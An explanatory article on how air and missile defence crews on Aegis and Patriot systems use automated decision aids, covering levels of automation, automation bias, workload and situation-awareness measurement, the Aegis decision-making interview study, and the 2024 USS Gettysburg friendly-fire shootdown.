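# Automated battle management aids and air and missile defence operators under workload

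## What air defence crews do and which parts can be automated

Air and missile defence is the work of finding aircraft and missiles in flight, deciding which of them threaten a ship, a base or a city, and stopping those that do. Much of the published research on how people do this work concerns Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne radar, command and missile system, and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based equivalent. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that both systems can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. Both still have crews. Crew members who identify contacts and decide on or supervise engagements are battle managers. The software that helps them is a decision aid, whether it only arranges information on a screen or fires the missile.

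Crews can fail to fire on an attacker or fire on a harmless aircraft. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark held fire on an inbound aircraft, and two Exocet missiles nearly sank the ship. A year later the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down. The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains the reasoning behind the programme.

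### One aircraft, from detection to the check of the result

If an aircraft takes off from a coastal airfield and turns towards an American cruiser, the crew in the ship's combat information center deals with it. They build the picture of the situation and direct weapons from there. For *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, Calfee and Rowe (2004) interviewed five experienced specialists, then modelled an eleven-person team of this kind on a cruiser that runs air defence for a carrier group.

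A ship's crew can learn of an aircraft from several sources. The radar systems controller runs the ship's main radar. The electronic warfare operator watches a passive receiver that picks up signals from other radars and may show what type of radar the aircraft carries. The tactical information coordinator handles the data links, over which other ships and aircraft report what they have found. A Patriot battery has one radar for searching, tracking and guiding its own missiles, and its crew works in a truck-mounted engagement control station. A battalion normally has six batteries, according to the U.S. Army's *FM 44-15-1*. They come under a battalion control shelter, which has one console for the tactical director and one for an assistant. The shelter also receives early warning and intelligence from outside the battalion.

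The contact now becomes a track, which the system follows over time under one number. Hutchins and Duffy (1992), in *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams*, describe what an Aegis operator sees on selecting a track in their simulator: its category and number, position, course, speed, altitude, bearing and range from the ship, and any reply to an electronic identification challenge. These are current values shown as text, so to notice a change, the operator has to remember the old value and compare it with the new one. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly give the example of track 7022, which was at 14,000 feet a minute ago and is at 10,000 now. The operator will notice this rapid descent only if they still remember the first number after looking at three or four other tracks.

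Identification comes next. On the cruiser, the identification supervisor sends an electronic challenge, known as Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which a cooperating aircraft's transponder answers automatically. When ordered, the supervisor also starts radio queries and then warnings. The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator manages the process. In a Patriot unit, the crew and the weapons control computer classify targets as unknown, friendly or hostile. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a field manual, the battalion's tactical director also has a voice circuit to the brigade reserved for identification.

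Identifying an aircraft does not establish whether it is hostile. Hutchins and colleagues count about twelve variables that a crew would use to judge identity and intent if every source were available, and two or three of them alone are not enough. Crews generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and worry more about one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. A pilot who slows down at low altitude might want better targeting information or might have a harmless reason. Some radars are fitted to both threatening and innocent aircraft. When the crew acts, for example by issuing a warning, it also gets evidence from whether the aircraft answers, turns away or keeps coming. Silence is ambiguous too, because the pilot may have no radio that can receive the warning.

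On the cruiser, the tactical action officers and the anti-air warfare coordinators decide whether a contact is neutral, suspect or hostile. The tactical action officers also fight the ship and the group on behalf of their commanders. Calfee and Rowe modelled the decision as a weighted sum of six cues (closing course, speed, altitude, electronic signal, origin and IFF mode), with thresholds that change with the general level of threat. A score of 460 makes a contact neutral in the calmest condition, suspect in the middle one and hostile in the most dangerous. Real officers do not add up points, but the thresholds came from experts' advice and naval practice, and they show how much an identification can depend on what the crew already expected that day.

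The crew may respond without firing by changing course, warning the aircraft again, or illuminating it with radar. Rules of engagement state when each step is allowed or required. If the decision is to fire, the force's anti-air warfare coordinator orders the weapons fired and the missile systems supervisor launches them. In a Patriot unit, the assistants at brigade and battalion discuss engagements over a second voice circuit. The battery's computer sends the launch command to a selected launcher and steers the missile towards the target. Older types of missile explode near the target, while the newer PAC-3 hits it directly.

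After the missiles are fired, someone has to find out whether they worked. In Calfee and Rowe's simulation, the crew may fire two missiles at a target and, if both miss, two more. Each missile has a 0.70 chance of success. If the two shots were independent, both would fail 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and the crew would have to start again with the aircraft much closer.

Crews seldom follow one aircraft at a time. The scenarios that Hutchins and colleagues ran with naval officers lasted about 25 minutes and contained 11 to 14 contacts of interest, on top of background traffic. The contacts were at different points in the sequence, and the officers had to revisit each one as its behaviour changed.

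### How much time there is

The crew of the Vincennes had three minutes and 40 seconds for everything from reading the sensors to the captain's decision. Settings that Calfee and Rowe used to test their simulation suggest that this was not unusually short. They included a query to an aircraft at 30 nautical miles, a warning at 20, and a hostile aircraft flying at 500 knots. At that speed, the aircraft covers the 30 miles in 3 minutes 36 seconds, and the warning comes 72 seconds after the query. A pilot who needs half a minute to find the right frequency uses nearly half of that interval.

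A ballistic missile leaves the crew less time. As a rough guide, a missile launched at 45 degrees with no air resistance takes √(2*R*/*g*) seconds to fly a distance *R*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. For 300 kilometres that gives about four minutes, with an arrival speed of about 1.7 kilometres per second. The missile crosses the last 100 kilometres in roughly a minute. Real trajectories differ, but not by enough to give a crew time for discussion. Identification takes much less work, because no airliner flies such a path and there is no pilot to warn, but the crew still has to know that the track is real. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that Patriot batteries operating close together could produce false targets on one another's screens, and that in automatic mode the operator had about 15 seconds to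 reject the computer's decision.

### Stages and levels of automation

"Automated" can describe a radar that points itself or a missile that launches itself, and the two affect the operator very differently. The usual way to distinguish them comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a task into four stages at which a machine can help: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The first two correspond to situation assessment, which Hutchins and colleagues describe as "what's going on", and the third to selecting a course of action, or "what to do about it".

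At the gathering stage a low level of automation is a machine that moves the sensor. A higher one sorts or highlights the incoming data, and a higher one still filters some of it out. At the analysis stage, low automation extends a trend into the future, and high automation combines many variables into one value. For the choice of action there is a ten-step scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978:

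1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only when its program calls for it.
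10. The computer acts with no human part at all.

Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes correspond to steps 5 and 6. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve a launch, which engineers call management by consent. In automatic mode the operator may only stop a launch, which is called management by exception. Aegis has a setting named Auto-Special for fast anti-ship missiles detected very close to the ship. The crew specifies the conditions beforehand, and the system fires at any contact that meets them. This belongs at about step 7, although the crew still decides in advance which class of contacts to fire at, without seeing the particular contact.

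The main kinds of aid fall on the scale roughly as follows.

| Kind of aid | Stage | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Display that organises information, such as a graph of a track's altitude over time | Gathering and analysis | Low to middle; the person draws the conclusion |
| Aid that identifies aircraft or ranks threats | Analysis | High; many cues become one label or rank |
| Aid that assigns weapons or proposes courses of action | Choosing an action | Steps 2 to 4 |
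| Semi-automatic engagement | Choosing and carrying out | Step 5 |
| Automatic engagement | Choosing and carrying out | Steps 6 and 7 |
| Adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between crew and machine | Any | Rises and falls with workload or events |

Where an aid belongs on the scale is a matter of judgement, and the categories overlap. A list of threats in order of danger formally counts as analysis, but a tired officer with one minute left could easily read it as a firing order. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that this produces a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. The scale works well enough for describing and sorting aids, but it cannot be used to predict which one will help.

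Some experimental evidence suggests that it matters which stage of a task is automated. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people worked on a simulated control task with varying degrees of automation. While the automation worked, they performed best when it carried out the actions, but people who had this help recovered worse when it failed. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness but improved performance only slightly. An aid can therefore do well on one measure and only moderately on another. The participants were not air defence crews, so the findings may not fully apply to such crews.

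More automated help can also leave operators with less information. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. One showed detailed data with light filtering, and the other was graphical and used a search algorithm to narrow the choices. In preliminary results, military users found that the detailed display overworked them and that the graphical one gave them too little information to understand the problem.

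### Supervisory control and automation bias

As a system becomes more automated, the operator's job changes from doing the task to watching it. Under this arrangement, called supervisory control, a computer runs the process while a person monitors it, gives it occasional commands and may intervene. The work is not necessarily easier, because the supervisor must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and take over, possibly after hours in which nothing happened.

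Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong. An operator may accept a bad recommendation or miss a danger because no alert appeared. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. They compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and conclude that doctrine, training and certification can build in the bias, even where two organisations use the same technology. Most writers on the subject discuss the friendly-fire shootdowns by Patriot units in 2003.

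Automation bias is hard to observe because an operator who agrees with a correct machine may have checked everything or nothing. The difference becomes visible only when the machine is wrong, so experiments on it have to include some wrong advice.

### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention, memory and time. In an experiment, the easiest things to measure are the number of tracks on the screen and how fast they arrive. In one study that Cummings and colleagues summarise, operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, with a new target every two or four minutes. Performance and situation awareness fell at 16 missiles, at both rates. But these measures describe the task, not how much it demands of the person. Ten airliners on their usual routes may take an officer less effort than one silent aircraft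 at 12,000 feet, and a veteran and a newcomer facing the same screen have different workloads.

A secondary task measures the operator's workload more directly. The operator does the main job and also, for example, acknowledges a light whenever it comes on. Slower or missed responses suggest that the main job has used up the operator's spare capacity. However, the extra task adds load of its own. Operators may also neglect the main job to keep up with the light, or ignore the light because they have decided it is unimportant.

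Rating scales rely on the operator's own report. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), developed in the 1980s. After a session, the person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance, effort and frustration. The researcher combines the six ratings into one score, often weighting each by how much it mattered to that person. The method is cheap and doesn't interrupt the task, but it depends on memory. A single score for a 25-minute scenario can also hide 90 seconds in which the operator lost control. A lower score doesn't always mean better work. Cummings and colleagues draw performance as a hump-shaped curve that is low when workload is either very high or very low.

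Situation awareness is a person's current understanding of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The psychologist Mica Endsley, whose definition most researchers use, calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. An officer may have perception without comprehension, for example by reading an altitude correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

The most direct way to test situation awareness is to ask operators what is happening. In Endsley's SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique), the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the displays and asks questions such as which tracks are closing on the ship, then compares the answers with the truth. Cummings and colleagues note that the interruption may disturb the work and that people who expect questions may watch the screen differently. The method also favours what a person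 can recite, so an officer who knows exactly where to look something up, but can't recall it, would score badly. Researchers could instead let people rate their own awareness, but those ratings reflect more about how people judge themselves than about what they know, since someone who has missed a track does not know to lower their score for it.

The remaining approach is to have experts judge what the crew did. Hutchins and Duffy's simulator timestamps each operator's actions, so that researchers can match them to events in the scenario, and records every voice channel separately. From these records, assessors can tell that a warning went out late or that nobody passed on a change of course, but not that an operator had a correct thought and didn't voice it, or made a correct decision for a bad reason. Assessors also need an agreed right answer to score against, and Hutchins and Duffy concede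 that there is none in extreme cases of deciding whether to shoot.

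## The Aegis cruiser study that found understanding the situation harder than choosing the response

Researchers can ask experienced officers how they reached a decision even when experts cannot agree on the right one. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) asked 31 experienced Aegis personnel about their decisions for *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*. They wanted to establish which decisions a cruiser's anti-air warfare officers make, how they make them and which cues they need, so that designers of training, displays and decision aids would know what to support. Kaempf, Klein and colleagues published the study in *Human Factors* in 1996 as *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*.

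The study is best known for concluding that Aegis officers find it harder to understand a situation than to choose a response. But its main data are counts of decisions, which don't measure difficulty, since officers may do something often because it is easy.

### From 14 incidents to 183 decisions

The researchers used the Critical Decision method, a semi-structured interview in which an officer recounts a real incident and works out the order of events with the interviewer. The interviewer then returns to each point where the officer made a judgement and asks what they noticed, what they thought it meant and whether they considered anything else.

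Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, explains why ordinary engineering methods are not enough. A diagram of data flows can show that information reaches the operator, but not how the operator uses it. Klein and his associates once watched three airline crews handle a simulated fuel leak. The flight engineers detected the leak from their gauges, but the gauges showed fuel levels rather than rates, and none of the engineers could estimate accurately how fast the fuel was going. None of them noticed when the leak stopped either, and the pilots went on taking actions that were no longer necessary. An Aegis operator who sees a track's current altitude but not its descent has the same problem.

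The 31 interviews produced accounts of 14 incidents, which the researchers describe as real problems the fleet had experienced. The researchers identified 183 decisions in these incidents, about 13 per incident. They classed 103 as situation assessment and 80 as choosing a course of action, and divided the 80 by purpose.

| Purpose of the decision | Number | Share of all 183 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the situation | 103 | 56% |
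| Improve the ship's position | 24 | 13% |
| Manage resources | 22 | 12% |
| Take the final action | 20 | 11% |
| Seek more information | 14 | 8% |

Officers meant only 20 of their 80 actions to settle the encounter. They took the other 60 to prepare for what might come next or to find out more. Assessment and action therefore overlap more than the totals show. An officer who radios an aircraft to see whether it answers has chosen an action, but the purpose is to understand the aircraft. Counting the 14 decisions to seek information as assessment would raise assessment's share from 56 to 64 per cent.

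### Feature matching and story generation

Kaempf and colleagues found that officers assessed situations in two ways. In feature matching, an officer compares what the contact is doing with situations they remember and picks the closest match. In story generation (also called story building), the officer has no good match, so they construct an explanation that would account for the facts. Hutchins and colleagues trace feature matching to a 1989 model by Noble, and story generation to Pennington and Hastie, who developed it from research on jurors. An officer with contradictory evidence about an aircraft is in a similar position to a juror, who has to turn scattered testimony into an account of what happened before choosing a verdict.

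Suppose a cruiser is 40 nautical miles from a coastal airfield that airliners and fighters both use. An aircraft takes off, climbs to 14,000 feet and heads for the ship at 420 knots, or seven nautical miles a minute. It doesn't answer the electronic identification challenge.

The officer has seen many departures from this airfield. Airliners climb steadily through this altitude on a route that passes near the ship, whereas an attacker would probably stay low. The missing reply doesn't fit an airliner well, but transponders fail and pilots forget to switch them on. On balance the contact resembles an airliner, so the officer treats it as one and expects it to keep climbing. This feature matching might take a few seconds, and the officer might not be aware of having made a decision.

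A minute later the aircraft is at 10,000 feet and has slowed to 360 knots. It has not answered two radio calls. The ship's receiver picks up a radar of a type that both military and civil aircraft carry. An airliner that has just taken off should not be descending, and an attacker would not normally start by climbing into full view. No remembered pattern fits well, so the officer has to work out a story that explains the aircraft's behaviour.

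The pilot may have slowed down to get better targeting information for an attack. That explains the descent and the silence, but not the climb. Or the pilot may want to frighten the ship's crew without firing, which explains the climb, the approach and the silence, and implies that the aircraft will soon turn away. The aircraft may also be an airliner in trouble. Its crew might be too busy to answer, but they would presumably be heading for a runway, and this aircraft is still heading for the ship.

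These stories lead to different predictions, so the officer can test them. If the ship changes course and the aircraft follows, the airliner story becomes hard to believe. The aircraft is now about 33 miles out and covers six miles a minute, so it will arrive in five and a half minutes. If the officer waits two minutes to see whether the pilot turns away, three and a half minutes will remain.

Officers used feature matching for about 87 per cent of assessments and story generation for 12 or 13 per cent, depending on the report of the study. Rounding probably explains the difference, since a split of 90 to 13 among the 103 assessments gives 87.4 and 12.6 per cent.

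### Choosing a response without comparing responses

Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes how experienced people act under pressure. A person who recognises a situation also recalls what usually works in it. They imagine carrying out that response and, if they see no serious problem, they do it. If they see a problem, they adjust the response or consider the next one that comes to mind. They don't compare several options side by side. If the officer in the example decides that the pilot is trying to frighten the crew, a further warning and a turn of the ship may come to mind at once, and the officer then only has to check whether there is enough time and room.

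Earlier decision aids assumed a different procedure. Hutchins and colleagues describe a decision maker who lists the options and criteria, weights each criterion, rates every option on every criterion, and picks the option with the highest total. Five options and six criteria would require 30 ratings and six weights. At five seconds each, these would take three minutes, most of the time the captain of the Vincennes had between first learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire.

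The Aegis officers arrived at 95 per cent of their courses of action through recognition. They compared several options in only 5 per cent of the decisions, or about four of the 80. They also tended to accept the first response that was good enough instead of searching for the best one, which psychologists call satisficing.

### Counting decisions and measuring difficulty

Even as a count, situation assessment has only a modest lead. If the 183 decisions were independent samples, the 56 per cent would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, which just includes an even split. The real margin is wider because the decisions come from only 14 incidents and so are not independent.

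A larger lead would not show that assessment is harder either, because an officer might update a contact's identity five times in a minute with little effort, then agonise over a single decision to fire. Researchers would need to know how long each kind of decision took, how much effort it required or how often officers got it wrong. Errors by simulated Aegis crews are better evidence of difficulty than the interviews.

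In summarising their results in 1993, Kaempf and colleagues concluded that officers "rely heavily on diagnostic decisions", but they did not rank diagnosis and choice of response by difficulty. Hutchins and colleagues, who designed a decision aid based on such findings, address difficulty more clearly. They call threat assessment "particularly difficult" because the information is often incomplete or fits several explanations. By contrast, the ship's orders and the political situation largely determine the broad choice of response (engage, monitor or do nothing). More specific actions, such as changing course or issuing a warning, depend on local conditions, and an officer can't tell which will work without an accurate assessment of the threat.

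This argument is plausible and fits what happened on the Stark and the Vincennes. Each captain had a response available that would have been right if his understanding of the aircraft had been right. But the argument rests on the structure of the task, and the interview counts neither prove nor contradict it.

The data on strategies come a little closer to measuring difficulty. Officers had to construct a story in about 13 of 103 assessments, and compared options in about four of 80 choices of action. If slow, deliberate reasoning is a sign of difficulty, assessments were difficult more often than choices of action. But with so few cases the gap could be due to chance, and building a story may take less effort than comparing options. Most assessments were also made by fast recognition, so if that shows that choosing a response was easy, it shows that most assessments were easy too.

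The method has biases. Officers remember odd encounters, and in air defence an encounter is often odd because nobody could tell what an aircraft was doing. A collection of memorable incidents would therefore include many difficult assessments even if these were a small part of the job. Officers also know how their incident ended, which can make an early guess look like confident recognition, and they may forget options they briefly considered and dropped. As a result, the 5 per cent figure for comparing options could be too low.

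The researchers also had a theory before they started. They took their method from naturalistic decision research, a field whose members already believed that experts recognise situations and seldom compare options. They placed every assessment in one of two categories, and some may have fitted only loosely.

Still, the interviews drew on experienced participants and real incidents in which mistakes had severe consequences, conditions a laboratory study would struggle to match. Klein doubts that experiments in which inexperienced people perform neatly defined tasks tell us much about such settings. The interviews are useful evidence of how officers reason, but much weaker evidence of which part of the job most needs help.

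### Coastal encounters and missile raids

The incidents also came from operations near coasts, where Hutchins and colleagues thought human judgement matters more than in all-out conflict. They thought existing battle management systems were well suited to all-out conflict. Near a coast, a ship shares crowded airspace with civil traffic and with the aircraft of countries that are hostile but not at war. An aircraft may come close for many reasons, and the crew has little room to move away. The main question in such an encounter is what the pilot intends.

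In a large missile raid, by contrast, the crew may know within seconds that the contacts are missiles, and then have to decide which interceptor to use on which missile. Suppose 24 missiles approach a ship with 40 interceptors, each with a 0.70 chance of success, the figure Calfee and Rowe used in their simulation. If the crew fires two interceptors at each missile until it runs out, it engages 20 missiles. On average, 1.8 of those get through, as do the four it never engaged, for a total of 5.8. If the crew instead fires one interceptor at every missile and a second at 16 of them, the average falls to 3.8. If there is time to fire one at each missile, see which survive and fire the rest at the survivors, the average falls below one.

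The crew has the same understanding of the raid in all three cases, and the results differ because it allocates its interceptors differently. The officers whom Kaempf and colleagues interviewed could not have recalled many such allocation decisions, since Aegis crews had little or no experience of large missile raids by 1993. The finding that officers rarely compare options may not apply to such raids either. Officers can recognise what to do when a situation resembles one they have met before, but few will have faced 24 missiles often enough to know how to divide 40 interceptors without comparing options.

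The crew still has to assess the situation during a raid. It has to know which missiles it has already hit and whether any contact is a decoy or a friendly aircraft returning home.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile reached it. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, and also tracked a third friendly aircraft without firing at it.

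The Navy published a redacted version of its investigation a year later. Investigators concluded that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team in the combat information center could not help him regain it. Evidently, situation awareness can still fail on an Aegis cruiser more than 30 years after the interviews.

The strike group had attacked targets in Yemen that evening, and Houthi forces responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crews expected. Air Force Times (2025) reports that commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors to voice concern. Later, the cruiser's watch believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and it had labelled the two Super Hornets "unknown".

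The ship's systems had also been failing. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities, had been down for about three hours earlier that night. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes several crew members' reports of intermittent faults in the IFF system, including out-of-date displays and replies that did not match data from another network. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An early-warning aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar too.

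The officers on watch did not know that the IFF system was faulty. The meaning of a missing reply depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to produce one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a contact has a one in five chance of being hostile on all other evidence, and that hostile contacts never reply. A missing reply raises that chance to 93 per cent if the system misses 2 per cent of friendly aircraft, but to only 45 per cent if it misses 30 per cent. An officer who had not been told about the fault could therefore reason sensibly from a missing reply and still be badly wrong.

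In the 1993 study's terms, this looks like feature matching with some of the features missing. Unknown contacts were approaching without IFF replies soon after a missile attack, when the watch thought no friendly aircraft were still in the air. That pattern resembles an incoming missile. Air Force Times quotes the investigators as describing the crew's assumption that Link 16 and IFF were working as "expectation and false belief". The published findings do not show how far the captain reasoned this way, and the investigators did not analyse his decision in these terms.

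The investigators did find that the captain had other evidence, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators criticised people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that officers across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, which makes it difficult to blame workload alone. However, they thought that physiological and psychological factors might have impaired the watch's understanding.

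The official summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasises people more than equipment. It attributes the misidentification partly to insufficient joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

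TWZ quotes a Navy official as telling reporters that the IFF fault involved the way systems worked together and was not limited to cruisers. Another official said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, had blamed the software more heavily before the Navy released its report. Relying on unnamed sources, he wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that three types of message could get stuck in the Aegis command software: IFF replies, position reports over Link 16 and reports from the electronic warfare operators. In his account, one operator received a valid friendly reply from the jet before the radar coverage was reduced for the helicopter. When the jet reappeared on radar, someone labelled it a hostile missile. Another operator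 recognised it from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck. Eyer thinks a spoken warning to the captain might have prevented the launch.

The Navy has not confirmed these details. If they are right, some members of the crew understood the situation and the captain did not. Kaempf and colleagues studied how individual officers interpret evidence, so their work would not fully explain why the correct interpretation didn't reach the captain.

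Poor decisions about how to respond made things worse. After the first report of the engagement, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The battle watch captain, who could have intervened on behalf of the strike group's admiral, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigators also concluded that the admiral should have stopped the cruiser from firing at the second jet. The crew had launched both missiles within about a minute, so the cease-fire order came too late to affect them, but the delay shows that people who learn of a mistake do not automatically respond correctly.

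The case is also a biased test of which kind of decision is harder. Every friendly-fire incident involves a failure to identify a target or to act on its identity, so studying only such incidents will always make assessment seem like the main problem. Between October 2023 and the shootdown, Houthi forces tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times. A fair comparison would include those engagements and count cases in which crews understood the threat but wasted interceptors or fired too late.

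The Gettysburg case suggests that a decision aid needs to show when the IFF system is unreliable. A display that arranged the jet's data more clearly, without showing that the IFF system was unreliable that night, would have made the missing IFF reply easier to notice and could have strengthened the impression that the jet was hostile.

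## How performance breaks down as workload rises

The Gettysburg's crew lacked reliable data, but a crew with good data can also make mistakes when it has more tracks than it can attend to. Hutchins and colleagues describe air defence decisions as limited both by sensors that give an incomplete or ambiguous picture and by the attention and memory of the people who interpret it. Fewer tracks would help an overloaded crew but would not fix a faulty IFF system. Each limit also makes the other worse. For example, an officer with doubtful data spends longer on each aircraft and has less time for the rest.

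### Attention, memory and unfinished tasks

People can think carefully about only one thing at a time, so an officer with several contacts has to switch between them, perhaps looking at three or four in a minute. While the officer studies one, the others can turn, dive or switch on a radar unnoticed. Hutchins and colleagues cite experiments in which, even on very simple tasks, people who had to watch for two signals detected them less reliably or had less time for each.

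Switching also strains memory, because an officer has to remember a track's earlier values to notice a change such as the descent of track 7022. A contact can have up to a dozen relevant data items, so twelve contacts could have 144. The officer must also remember what the crew has done about each contact, how the contact responded and what the crew should do next. People remember a list less reliably when they have to keep reordering it and changing its contents, and this list changes constantly. An officer who forgets a weapon's launch range can ask a colleague, but then both lose time and the voice circuit gets busier.

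Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, list mistakes that officers made in simulated encounters. Officers recalled track 7003 as 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and associated a completed action with the wrong track. The last mistake can be especially harmful because a crew that wrongly believes it has warned an aircraft may take the pilot's silence as a refusal to answer. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe a scenario in which a team repeatedly used a neutral aircraft's track number instead of a hostile aircraft's when passing information and giving orders.

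Interruptions leave tasks half done. Suppose an officer has warned track A once and intends to warn it again at 20 nautical miles. When A is at 22 miles, a colleague reports that track B has switched on a radar, and the officer spends 40 seconds on B. At 500 knots, A covers five and a half miles in that time, so it is at about 16 miles when the officer returns to it and has to remember that the second warning is overdue.

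Stress makes an operator's work harder because it reduces working memory and leads people to attend to fewer cues. Morrison and colleagues saw officers keep their first assessment of a track throughout a scenario, whatever they learned later. Rechecking an old conclusion takes attention that a busy officer may not have. These officers had too much work, but too little also hurts performance because bored operators miss signals.

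### A queue as an illustration

A simple queue shows how a modest increase in traffic can overwhelm an officer who was coping. In this invented example, one officer deals with new tracks in order of arrival and needs an average of 40 seconds for each. If a track arrives every 60 seconds on average, the officer is busy two-thirds of the time. A new track still often has to wait, because tracks arrive irregularly and some take longer than others.

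In the standard model, when a new track arrives, an average of *L* others are waiting or in progress. The officer needs an average of *S* seconds for each of these and the new one, so the new track spends *W* = *S*(1 + *L*) seconds in the system. The average number of tracks in the system also equals the arrival rate, λ, multiplied by the time each one stays, so *L* = λ*W*. Combining the two equations gives *W* = *S*/(1 − λ*S*), where λ*S* is the fraction of time the officer is busy.

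When a track arrives every 60 seconds, the mean time in the system is 40/(1 − 0.667), or 120 seconds. When one arrives every 48 seconds, it is 40/(1 − 0.833), or 240 seconds, so a 25 per cent rise in traffic doubles the mean time.

Interruptions fit into the same model. If the officer loses five seconds per track working out where they had got to, each track now takes 45 seconds.

| Average gap between new tracks | Mean time in system at 40 seconds per track | Mean time in system at 45 seconds per track |
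|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds | 80 seconds | 103 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 180 seconds |
| 48 seconds | 240 seconds | 720 seconds |
| 42 seconds | 840 seconds | Grows without limit |

The five seconds hardly matter in light traffic, but at one track every 48 seconds they triple the delay. An aid that saves an officer a few seconds per track could therefore seem useless in a quiet trial but be very valuable in a busy one.

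The model exaggerates delays and backlogs. It assumes that handling times vary widely. If every track took exactly 40 seconds, the delay would be only 80 seconds at 60-second gaps and 140 seconds at 48-second gaps. The figures are also long-run averages, and a 25-minute encounter would end before the largest backlogs had built up. Officers also don't take tracks strictly in order. In their computer model of an Aegis crew, Calfee and Rowe gave each simulated crew member a queue of messages sorted by priority. A contact moved up if it was new, close or approaching, or if nobody had examined it for some time.

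The model understates the workload in one respect, because it removes a track once the officer has dealt with it, while real tracks need repeated checks. An officer who has twelve tracks and looks at each for five seconds every minute has no time left to warn anyone or talk to the captain.

A crew cannot let an approaching aircraft wait for 12 minutes, so it has to save time by looking at each track more briefly, skipping steps or ignoring some tracks. If crews respond to overload this way, most of their errors should be omissions.

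### The Navy's baseline experiment

Before testing a decision aid, the Navy's TADMUS programme measured how officers performed with simulated versions of the displays already in use. Hutchins and colleagues report this baseline experiment, in which twelve active-duty officers worked in six pairs, each with a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. After about an hour and a half of orientation and training, each pair went through four scenarios in a simulated Aegis combat information center. These were the 25-minute encounters described earlier, with 11 to 14 contacts of interest.

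Naval personnel working for the researchers played the four supporting members of the team. Hutchins and Kowalski explain that in ten pilot sessions with complete teams, the supporting crews had varied widely, and some had hampered experienced commanders by passing information late or not using standard procedures. Using the same trained people in those roles made the pairs easier to compare.

The pilot scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf, where 120 to 180 background contacts at once were not unusual. The designers made many contacts ambiguous and left the encounters unresolved. An aircraft might ignore every warning, come close and then fly away, as often happens at sea. The researchers could not score the officers on whether they had guessed an aircraft pilot's intentions correctly, so they scored what the officers did during the encounters.

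The researchers used recordings and timed transcripts to count "tactically significant" errors, meaning those that could cause deaths or serious political embarrassment. These were errors in which officers lost situation awareness, failed to defend the ship when an approaching contact was within weapon range, or broke the rules of engagement. Three Navy experts' rankings of the runs by number of errors agreed closely (Kendall's W = 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). This statistic measures agreement on the rankings only, so the experts could still have disagreed about how many errors each run contained.

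The mean number of serious errors was 14, with a range of 9 to 22 and a standard deviation of 3.7. On average, the officers performed half the actions that the rules of engagement required.

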